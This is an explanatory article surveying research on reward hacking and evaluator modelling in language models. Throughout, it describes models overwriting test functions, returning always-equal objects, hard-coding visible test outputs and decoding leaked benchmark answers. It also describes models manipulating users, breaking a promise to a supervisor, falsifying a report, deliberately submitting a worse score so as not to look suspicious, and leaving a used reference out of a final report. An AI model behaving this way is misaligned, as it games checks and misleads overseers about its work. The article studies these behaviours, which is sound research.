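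Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built an open version of this experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. They took 103 programming problems and made the test cases wrong, so a correct program would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. A system prompt included hints about these exploits. In another set of runs, they first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented exploitation as a helpful way for developers to find flaws.

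With the documents, nearly every run was exploiting the tests after 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps. Without them, the policy learned more slowly and less reliably. Exploit knowledge may not explain the whole difference, because the documents also expressed approval, and Jose and Stastny think that both contributed. The comparison group already had hints in its prompt, so both groups started with some knowledge of the exploits. The test cases were also wrong, so honest solutions couldn't earn reward, and domain knowledge couldn't provide an alternative to the exploits, as it can in ordinary training.

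Knowledge of an exploit can also be very narrow. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems with the answer leaked in the prompt. The model earned its reward by copying the leaked answer without learning to solve the problems, and it failed when the researchers removed the answer or replaced it with a wrong one.

### Permission to exploit

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that they could prevent much of the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that exploitation was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learns to exploit the tests, but because it is following instructions when it does so, training seems less likely to make it misbehave more generally. Rogero notes that the technique has gaps and that researchers don't understand well why it works.

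Jose and Stastny reproduced the benefit of inoculation. Their inoculated policies exploited the tests but scored about as low on misalignment as policies that had never learned to exploit them. The synthetic documents expressed a similar kind of approval, and models trained on them described exploitation favourably, even when challenged. After reinforcement learning, however, these models were more misaligned than the models that had only received hints.

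Golechha, Black and Bloom got less encouraging results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication at the UK AI Security Institute using several open models. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, those models consistently learned to exploit their tasks but became misaligned only in some cases. Jose and Stastny add that the replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

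A prompt can give an agent knowledge of a loophole, permission to use loopholes, or both. An experiment that supplies both can't show how much the knowledge alone contributes to exploitation.

### Finding the loophole without a hint

*Steering RL Training* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems and gave it almost no information about the loophole. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace this function by defining its own with the same name.

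Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in only 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a countermeasure, it was exploiting the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end, it did so in about 79% of test answers, and in another 14% it gave a correct solution but still replaced the function. Wong varied the function's name in these tests, so the model had learned something more general than the name run_tests().

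Search can explain how the policy found the loophole. At the starting rate of 0.09%, the policy would need about 770 answers for an even chance of one attempt. If each step drew 256 answers, as the stated batch size suggests, this would take about three steps. By step 80, the starting rate alone would have produced about 18 attempts. Correct answers were rare, so a successful exploit would usually have scored far above the others in its group. The long delay was therefore probably the time training took to make a rare behaviour common. In one check for *Which Loopholes Get Found*, the judge accepted every answer in a certain faulty format, but exploitation began only at step 150, after about 300 such answers.

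Knowledge could also shorten this stage, though perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of an exploit by the same factor. For the exploit rate to rise from 0.09% to 79%, the odds must grow about 4,200-fold. If a hint raised the starting rate a hundredfold, to 9%, the odds would need to grow only 38-fold, which would take about 44% as many steps. Real training is less regular, but the example suggests why a large increase in knowledge may change onset only moderately when the exploit is already common enough for training to sample it.

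*SimHack* (2026) uses a similar loophole to predict onset from the starting rate. It samples 1,024 answers to each problem before training and counts the exploits. An average rate of 0.09% would give about one exploit per problem, so the estimate for any single problem would be very uncertain, but combining many problems would give a much better estimate.

Wong also tried giving the policy more information. One prompt explained that the function checked test cases and raised an error when one failed. Another explained that writing a function called run_tests() would overwrite the real one. The policy learned to exploit the loophole within 200 steps under both prompts, but under the first prompt it did so in only about 21% of answers. This could be chance, since each prompt was tried in only one training run, but it is a reason to doubt that more information about the scorer always leads to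 more exploitation.

Models can find other loopholes by chance too. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a 2026 study in which Pin-Yu Chen's team trained language models in four deliberately flawed settings, without instructing them to cheat. In one setting, a model answered questions and reported whether its own answers were correct, with only occasional audits. Models happened to claim success falsely, received a reward, and then did so more often.

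Another setting rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference text. Training rewarded this superficial overlap from the beginning, so no rare discovery was needed. In the search formula, $p$ was therefore already high, and more knowledge of the loophole would have made little difference.

Chen's team also found that models that had learned one exploit discovered others faster. A new model trained on an exploitative model's outputs cheated more as well. Search can therefore create knowledge that makes later searches easier, and developers can pass that knowledge to another model without describing any loophole.

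### Seeing how the score is calculated

METR's results suggest that seeing the scoring code could make exploitation much more likely. METR found exploitation in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks in which the model could see the entire scoring function, exploitation was more than 43 times as common, occurring in about 30% of runs or more. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually exploited the scorer in every run. METR suggests that seeing the function made it easier to bypass and also made the model more likely to consider bypassing it.

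The comparison has several problems, though. METR says that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that they use different scaffolding, the software through which a model acts. METR also searched for exploits differently. On RE-Bench, it inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found exploits. On HCAST, another model flagged suspicious runs for people to review, and METR calls this monitor crude and says it may have missed cases. Detection alone is unlikely to explain a 43-fold difference, but without a test that hides and reveals the scoring code on the same tasks, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from visibility.

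Seeing a flaw in the scoring code is not enough to make a model exploit it. Hu and colleagues gave Haiku simple programming problems together with the code that would grade its answers. The code let a submitted program replace the test function, and its comments pointed out the flaw. After training that taught it only to format its answers, Haiku tried to exploit the flaw in 0.02% of cases. The version trained on documents about an exploitative Claude tried in 0.09% and succeeded in 0.03%. After more realistic training, the rate was zero or close to it.

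In *Steering RL Training*, showing the model the test function seemed to raise the rate of tampering before training. Two other versions of the task included the function in the prompt and asked the model to return it with the solution. In those versions, the untrained model tampered with the function often enough to measure, whereas it almost never overwrote a function whose code it hadn't seen. Some of this tampering may have been accidental, because a model that has to copy a function can miscopy it or leave it out.

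Knowing what the user wanted did little to stop o3 from planning exploits. After o3 had planned one exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also ran a single task 20 times under each of several prompts. Rogero reports that o3 planned an exploit in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods that the designer probably intended. With only 20 runs per prompt, the differences between prompts mean little, but the rate clearly stayed high.

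People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had used this kind of exploit. METR adds that they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which they occasionally did.

### Recognising BrowseComp

A model may also know which test it is taking. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out that its question came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to Rogero, the model then found the benchmark's answers online and decoded them. Across independent runs, Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures.

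The model relied on general knowledge and technical skill in these runs, and blind search is a poor explanation for its behaviour. It had to suspect that the question was a test, identify the test, find the answers and make them readable. Random attempts would be very unlikely to complete these steps in any realistic number of runs, because the runs were independent and the model could not carry over what it had learned from one to the next. Earlier training may well have rewarded similar habits, so search could have helped to form the behaviour before these runs.

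Recognition alone wasn't enough, since 16 of the 18 attempts failed. The successful attempts needed hardly any evaluator modelling, because a model with the answer key doesn't have to predict which answers the evaluator will accept.

Agents can also exploit a leak on problems they are able to solve without it. In its list of corrections for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic identified 11 unintended solutions to BrowseComp problems in a multi-agent test, without describing them as deliberate. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the problems, eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

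### Effects on onset, frequency, depth and sophistication

Knowledge of an exploit most clearly affects when exploitation starts, though the experiments usually combine that knowledge with approval. Jose and Stastny's synthetic documents made exploitation start earlier, but runs that learned to exploit the tests ended up doing so in nearly 100% of answers with or without the documents. A measurement halfway through training would have shown a large difference in frequency, which would have almost disappeared among those runs by the end. The documents also raised the share of runs that learned to exploit the tests, so they increased frequency across all runs.

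Knowledge has a less certain effect on depth, because a model may know a great deal about how graders work and still gain nothing if the grader has no flaw it can reach. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks that hides its grading from the models, reports exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials. One model tried to hide forbidden changes by editing the program that collected its changes. Another tried to recover hidden answers by guessing the private numbers that had generated them. Neither attempt worked, and tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. Only eight of the 38 attempts earned any reward, and the researchers set those scores to zero.

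A model that wrongly believes a loophole exists can attempt more exploits without getting more of them accepted. On one programming task, METR often saw models write code to read the answers to contest problems, although the answers were not available. METR counted these attempts as exploits because it suspected that models had learned the habit by exploiting tasks successfully during training.

Domain knowledge probably affects the sophistication of exploits most. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that many exploits by recent models would have been too difficult for any model from before 2024, even one inclined to try them. On this account, difficult exploits become more frequent once a model has enough skill to carry them out, but it's unclear how further skill affects their frequency. Exploit knowledge can instead make exploits simpler,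 as when a 3-billion-parameter model has a leaked answer in its prompt and only has to copy it.

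## What modelling the evaluator adds

Evaluator modelling requires a policy to predict how its evaluator will respond and to act on that prediction. A pupil may know exactly what flatters an examiner and still write an honest essay, which would meet only the first condition. A policy can copy a leaked answer, or pad essays because training rewarded long ones, without any idea of how its evaluator works.

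As with the essay grader, a policy that acts from habit and one that predicts its evaluator's judgments can produce the same outputs until they learn something new about the evaluator. The most informative experiments therefore change what a policy believes about its evaluator, or interfere with the part of the network that seems to represent the evaluator.

### The human simulator and the training game

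*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) contains a well-known thought experiment about a policy that predicts its evaluator. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a second network answers people's questions about what the system knows. People train the second network on cases where they can check the answers, hoping it will learn to report what the system knows. It could instead become a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that as its answer. Both strategies earn the same reward until someone fools the cameras, for example by putting a picture of the diamond in front of them. The human simulator would then answer that the diamond is safe.

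Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) applies a similar idea to the whole of training. A model that plays the *training game* understands how people train it and does whatever earns the most reward, including deceiving them when that earns more than honest work.

Both arguments concern models that can predict people well, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found a related behaviour in much smaller ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained chat models, including one with 8 billion parameters, on feedback from simulated users. Even when only about 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate those users and behave normally with the others. The experiment shows that a small model's exploits can depend on who the evaluator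 is, but not that the model predicts the evaluator's reaction, since training could have linked each kind of user to a kind of reply without any such prediction.

### Looking for the model of the evaluator before the exploits

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tried to observe evaluator modelling as it develops. They used reinforcement learning to train the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on 3,200 competitive-programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares equal to anything, exit before the tests finished, or add a configuration file that changed how the tests ran. The gold reward was the share passed in the complete suite. The model saw the problem statement but not the tests or any description of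 the loopholes.

Beigi and colleagues count an answer as an exploit if its proxy reward is at least 0.8 and its gold reward is below 0.1. They divide evaluator modelling into three components:

- *Correctness self-assessment*: the model judges whether a program solves the task.
- *Proxy recognition*: the model predicts what the evaluator will accept or reject.
- *Exploit reasoning*: the model identifies a specific way to pass the tests without solving the task.

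Beigi and colleagues showed each checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) the same set of programs and asked it one question for each component. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. The researchers also scored the reasoning the policy wrote while solving problems and looked for the three components in its *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text.

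| | Appears in activations | Appears in answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | Step 22 | Step 27 |
| Proxy recognition | Step 43 | Step 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | Step 96 | Step 103 |

Sustained exploitation began around step 164, the first of two consecutive evaluations at which at least 25% of answers were exploits. The exploit rate eventually reached about 65%. The share of answers that passed the gold tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

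About a third of the exploit reasoning that the policy revealed when asked directly was missing from what it wrote while solving problems.

### An exploit that came before the explanation

The policy was producing exploits before it could explain them well, even though the order of the components suggests that it learns first to judge its work, then to predict the tests, and finally to work out how to beat them. At step 40 in an example from Beigi and colleagues, more than 60 steps before exploit reasoning crossed its threshold, the policy submitted an object that equals everything. It seemed to treat this as a real solution, describing the object as "ensuring equality with the target". By step 140 it was writing that the object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests.

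The totals show the same change. When the policy discussed a fixed set of exploits, it defended 82% of them as correct at step 40 and 14% at step 200, while the share it acknowledged as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. At least some exploits therefore seem to have begun as mistakes that the tests rewarded and that the policy came to understand later. Everitt and colleagues had allowed for this when they cited Dennett on competence that precedes comprehension.

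The scoring method also makes the early components look stronger than they are. A reply scores high on correctness self-assessment if it gives a clear, well-justified verdict, even if the verdict is wrong. That explains how the score could pass its threshold at step 27 even though the policy was still defending most exploits at step 40.

The questions also give the policy hints. One question is whether a limited evaluator, "such as an incomplete test harness", would accept the program. Another is how the program could pass such an evaluator while failing the task. The policy therefore doesn't have to think of the evaluator unprompted, and it may not have to invent an exploit, because the program may already contain one. A high score shows that the policy can recognise a loophole when asked about it, which is partly exploit knowledge.

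### Forecasting exploitation

Beigi and colleagues combined the three components into one score to forecast exploitation. The score is the percentage of exploits in a fixed set for which the policy's replies earn at least 4 out of 5 on every component. It passed 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained exploitation began.

They then grouped 200 checkpoints by this score and by how often the policy was exploiting the tests at the time. The table gives the rate of exploitation 20 steps later:

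| Current rate of exploitation | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| In between | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A policy with a high score that rarely exploited the tests was more likely to exploit them 20 steps later than a policy with a low score that already exploited them in 15% to 30% of answers. A developer who watched only the current exploitation rate would miss this warning.

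This doesn't show that the ability to explain exploits causes exploitation. The score and the rate of exploitation both rise during training, so among checkpoints with little exploitation, those with high scores are probably further along and closer to the point where exploitation rises sharply. The comparison controls for the current rate but not for the training step. The number of training steps might predict exploitation nearly as well. Comparing runs that start exploiting at very different times would be a better test.

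The score also tracked how often the policy gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding, and it explained 77% of the variation between checkpoints. It rose about 45 steps before the misaligned answers did, which makes it useful as a warning. But here too, something else that grows during training could be driving both.

### Closing two loopholes out of three

Beigi and colleagues also tested how the policy responds when its evaluator changes. Around step 180, when about 40% of its answers were exploits, they made several copies of the policy and continued training each under a different reward, without telling the copies about the change.

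Three copies each had two of the three loopholes closed, and each copy moved to the one that was still open. After 60 steps, exploits of that loophole made up 49% to 61% of all answers, depending on the loophole, and 85% to 91% of all exploits.

Much of this would be expected from search alone, since only the open loophole still earned reward. But the policy's ability to explain that loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before its use of the loophole rose. This is some evidence that the ability to explain it contributed to the change, though both may have grown from the first few rewarded examples, and the improvement in explanation may have become measurable sooner.

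In another copy, they switched to the gold reward. Exploitation fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the combined score stayed at about 73%. After 80 steps they restored the original proxy reward. Exploitation passed 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time, so a defence that only stops the behaviour may leave the policy able to resume it quickly.

The policy restarted from a rate of 3%, which gave training more exploits to reinforce than at the beginning. This higher starting rate is probably not the whole explanation. Going from 3% to 25% multiplies the odds of an exploit by about 11. At the same pace, the first run's 164 steps would have multiplied them by about 50 million, so that run would have had to start from about one exploit in 150 million answers, far too rare for training to find. Exploitation must therefore have grown faster the second time.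 The policy had kept something that made exploits easier to relearn, although that could be a stored habit rather than a prediction of what the tests would accept.

The policy's ability to explain exploits also stayed high when Beigi and colleagues closed all three loopholes, and fell back to about 15% only under random rewards. A policy can therefore understand how its evaluator fails without exploiting those failures.

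### Removing the internal representation

A representation of the evaluator might develop during training without affecting the policy's choices. To test for an effect, Beigi and colleagues recorded the policy's activations as it read their questions at step 200. For each component, they averaged the activations that preceded high-scoring replies and subtracted the average for low-scoring ones. The difference is a direction in activation space, which they could then remove while the policy was working to see how its answers changed.

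Removing the directions for all three components together reduced the rate of exploitation by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Adding the directions increased exploitation. Removing them lowered the policy's accuracy on coding problems without the evaluator only from 61% to 59%, so it did not simply make the policy worse at programming. Removing a direction associated with successful coding lowered accuracy to 44%.

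This is better evidence than the forecast because it comes from changing something inside the policy and observing the effect. But it's not clear what the directions represent. Removing them also reduced *narrowly honest* solutions and increased ordinary failures. Beigi and colleagues use that term for solutions that pass the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones.

The directions may represent what the tests check. If so, the policy was modelling its evaluator and using the model for both honest and dishonest answers. A pupil who knows which topics will be on an exam can likewise use that knowledge to revise or to prepare a crib sheet, and would find both harder without it. Alternatively, the directions may carry exploit knowledge, meaning specific tricks the policy had learned for getting past the tests, some of them exploits and some partial solutions.

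The directions come from step 200, when exploits were already common, so they may affect established exploitation without having been needed for it to develop. An experimenter could test this by removing the directions during training from step 50 onwards. If sustained exploitation still began around step 164, evaluator modelling would look like a by-product of training on exploitable rewards. If it began much later or not at all, modelling would be part of the cause.

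### A size threshold

Beigi and colleagues repeated the training with other models, and in an appendix they report the combined score and the rate of exploitation at the end:

| Qwen2.5 model | Combined score | Rate of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | 8% |
| 7 billion | 62% | 48% |
| 14 billion | 78% | 65% |

The smallest model did not learn to explain exploits and developed little tendency to use them. OLMo and Llama 3 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave results similar to Qwen's.

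This fits the idea that a policy has to be able to model its evaluator before it can exploit it. But the smallest model probably also knew less about Python and testing software, and may have produced too few exploits for training to reinforce. It would have had trouble explaining them too, so we can't tell from its low score whether it lacked the knowledge or the ability to model the evaluator.

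Among the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models, versions trained to follow instructions scored higher than the base versions. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 model had the highest score in this comparison, 82%, but exploited the tests in only 48% of its answers, a lower rate than the other instruction-tuned models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training partly suppressed its exploits.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs about the grader

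In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs about its evaluator while keeping the model's size and earlier training fixed. They call the evaluator a *grader* and define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

Simply telling the model what the grader prefers doesn't work well, because the model may not believe it or may suspect a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 noticed that the grader and users wanted different things, decided that it was a test, and sided with the users. Højmark and colleagues instead trained the models further on thousands of synthetic documents, such as articles, memos and textbook passages, that presented the grader's preferences as fact. These documents describe only what the grader and others prefer, never how AI models respond.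 Hu and colleagues had earlier used similar documents that described how Claude behaves, so a model could imitate the character.

A single belief would still be ambiguous. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes *list comprehensions*, a compact way to build a list in Python, and starts using them. It might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies. The first learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the second learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is

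$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is how often a copy uses feature $f$, here comprehensions, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the rival authority. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the grader gap is 70 points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap.

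They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. The conflicts were between the grader and either users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. They concerned comprehensions, quotation marks and ways of handling errors, where neither option is better. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones in all three comparisons. Gaps for pairs that did not include the grader changed much less.

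That last comparison matters because a later checkpoint might just absorb documents better, in which case it should also have become more responsive to users and leadership. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether longer reasoning could explain the rise and concluded that it could not. But the rise was clear in only some coding evaluations, with mixed results in others, and the evidence comes from one training run of one model.

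### A promise to a supervisor

Preferences about quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a conflict between honesty and completing a task. In one evaluation, a model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming job. To get the administrator rights that the tool requires, it must promise a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy had learned the opposite. The table gives how often each broke its promise:

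| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late checkpoint was honest depended heavily on which behaviour it believed the grader would reward. A similar pattern appeared in another evaluation, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report.

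After learning from the documents that the grader rewards completion, the late checkpoint behaved much as it had before. Perhaps it already assumed that graders reward completion, which would be reasonable after a long run on tasks that rewarded it. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets made honesty more salient to the model, which is a reason to compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original.

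The experiment shows that a policy can use a belief about its evaluator to choose its actions. It does not show that the policy can work out a real evaluator's errors, because the researchers supplied the belief, and the belief was false. To exploit an evaluator this way, a policy must tend to act on its predictions about the evaluator, and those predictions must be accurate where the evaluator is wrong.

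### Exploits without reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A model may reward hack without reward-seeking if it has learned to mark every difficult test as one to skip but doesn't represent the evaluator at all. Conversely, a model may think constantly about what the grader wants and still do honest work because it believes honest work will earn the reward.

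Two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, show how the two can be related in practice. Redwood rewarded them for passing unit tests, and both learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured the grader gap for comprehensions, averaged over the three rival authorities, and compared each model with its original version:

| Model | Gap before reward-hacking training | Gap afterwards |
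|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents about comprehensions didn't mention editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them can't explain the change in gpt-oss-120b. The training seems to have taught it a more general tendency to do what graders reward. Reinforcement on exploits increased reward-seeking here, which supports the idea that evaluator modelling can be a by-product of the same training. That modelling could then lead to other kinds of exploits.

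Kimi K2.5 also learned to edit the tests, but its grader gap remained small. The model may have exploited the tests with little reward-seeking. The small gap may also reflect a problem with the measurement, since the documents described an OpenAI grader and OpenAI's leadership, which probably mean less to a model from another company.

To check that the method measures what they intended, Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps matched the trained target in every case. In three other evaluations, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model and to the original model's existing preference for the grader. The documents could also be biased towards the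 grader, but they were the same for every o3 checkpoint, so this wouldn't explain why the gap grew during the run.

### Following a hint about the reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test that puts the conflict into a single prompt. In one version, the user asks for an odd number, but a stray block of metadata suggests that the grader rewards even ones. A late checkpoint from the o3 run reasoned about what the grader would reward and answered 4.

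To test whether the model simply follows any conspicuous hint, the researchers renamed the field that contained the hint. The model followed hints about a "score" or a "grade", and did so more often later in training, but it didn't follow the hint when the name suggested something undesirable, such as a cost or a loss. Its response therefore depended on what the field meant, which a habit of copying hints would not easily explain.

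The late checkpoint also put considerable work into reading the hint. When the researchers wrote it in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, the model decoded it through reasoning alone and then followed it. Telling the model that following the hint would be misaligned and unwanted reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. A warning that a human would review its reasoning did not eliminate it either, and in some cases the model convinced itself that the warning was a bluff.

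This last result shows both a strength and a weakness of evaluator modelling. The model had no evidence that the warning was false, and its long chains of guesses about what the testers really wanted could support almost any answer. A policy that models its evaluator can therefore make kinds of errors that a policy following a simple habit cannot.

Commenters on the post disagree about whether the model pursues reward for its own sake or to avoid retraining so that it can pursue some other goal later. One commenter argues that a model with a hidden goal would be unlikely to reveal its misalignment through such a crude trick. Another replies that developers rarely retrain a model heavily over such behaviour, so the model would have little reason to hide it. The motive matters a great deal for how the model would behave without oversight, but less for evaluator exploitation, because in both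 cases the model chooses its output by predicting what will earn reward.

The released version of o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint did. Safety training probably explains this, though it may have taught the model to recognise such tests rather than to pursue reward less.

### Grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic has looked for similar signs in its own models. Højmark and colleagues report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adjusted their output to suit. Monitoring the model's activations also revealed signs of *grader awareness* in about 5% of sampled training episodes, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

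Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, contains a more detailed study. The researchers sampled activations from coding episodes and used another network to translate them into short descriptions. They separated *nominal* awareness, where the model only represents that a grader exists, from *exploitative* awareness, where it considers how the grader will interpret its actions. Most of the awareness was nominal, and the exploitative kind occurred almost entirely in environments that Anthropic had already classified as likely to encourage exploitation of model-based graders. Both kinds increased during training, but nominal awareness increased more.

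The translating network can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic compared its output with simpler measurements of the activations, and the two broadly agreed. The study did not use the final version of the model, which Anthropic cautions might give different results.

To find out whether the awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed it while the model worked in the environments most open to exploitation. The model then spent less effort presenting minor decisions as careful judgement calls, advertising its own good conduct and declaring that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, most of all when they suppressed the direction most specifically associated with exploiting a language-model judge. This suggests that representing the grader helped the model earn reward.

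However, suppressing the awareness changed how the model presented its work much more than how it solved the problem. Beigi and colleagues found a larger effect on exploitation, but they trained their policy on tests with three planted loopholes, so it had much more to gain by exploiting them.

Grader awareness was also low in transcripts of Anthropic's internal use of the model. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the presentation habits became less common, but awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts must also have encouraged those habits. Some may be responses the model learned to give to certain kinds of task, without predicting anything about a grader.

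### Making an exploit look honest

Evaluator modelling may matter most when an exploit has to satisfy someone who may score it later. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

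Search guided only by the score would not favour this choice, since the perfect answer would have scored higher. The model gave up some proxy reward because it predicted how a second evaluator, a person reviewing the result, might react. Training could teach the same caution by trial and error if reviewers had often penalised perfect scores, but the model explained its choice by referring to a check that hadn't happened.

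In another case, found by Anthropic while monitoring the training of Claude Mythos 5, a coding agent discovered the reference solution in a project's version history. The task did not prohibit using it. The agent followed the reference, justified its choice as ordinary engineering, and left the reference out of its final report. According to a translation of the agent's activations, the justification had to look like good practice rather than an attempt to match the grader. The translation may be unreliable, but the report does omit the reference, so a reviewer who read only the report would not have known where the solution came from.

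## What comparisons between released models and the 2026 incidents show

Released models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them is a poor substitute for changing one ability at a time. But they are the models people use, and several groups have asked whether the more capable ones exploit their evaluators more. Rogero reviewed the results in September 2026 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and concluded that exploits have become more sophisticated as models have improved, but that the evidence on frequency is mixed. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally exploited their evaluators more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Results on one academic benchmark showed the same general pattern, except among Anthropic's Claude models, while results on another showed the opposite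 pattern.

Much of this conflict comes from what each group counted as an exploit, and from how much room its tasks left for honest work.

### Stronger models with smaller gaps

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, and could revise its program many times. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test might need all three. Zhao and colleagues measure exploitation as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

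All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, passed fewer hidden tests, so they had a larger gap between their visible and hidden pass rates. The gap also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program.

Much of this may not reflect skill at exploiting tests. If every model passes 98% of the visible tests, a model that passes 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 38 points, and a model that passes 85% has a gap of 13. The gap is then almost the same as the failure rate on hidden tests, which should be higher for weaker models anyway. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had written a separate routine for each feature, and the routines didn't work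 together. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its proxy reward was too high because the visible tests missed the fault, but the agent hadn't tried to exploit them.

One deliberate exploit shows how search can contribute to exploitation. An agent asked to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Writing the table took skill, but the search procedure discarded the genuine compiler because the table scored higher. In other runs, longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

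### Tasks with no honest solution

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made it impossible to pass the tests honestly in *ImpossibleBench*. They took tasks from two coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. One version changes a single test to expect a wrong answer, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so they count every pass as an exploit.

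GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real software projects when one test was wrong and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It was also the best model on the original tasks, and more capable models generally passed more of the impossible versions. The Claude models were an exception, since Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 passed fewer than the older Sonnet 3.7. Pass rates were much lower on self-contained contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one wrong test.

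Passing an impossible task takes ability as well as willingness to exploit the tests. If only one test is wrong, a model that writes a special case for it still has to get the rest of the program right, so a weak model could be as willing as a strong one and still fail. This may be why Zhong and colleagues found more exploitation on tasks whose original versions were easier.

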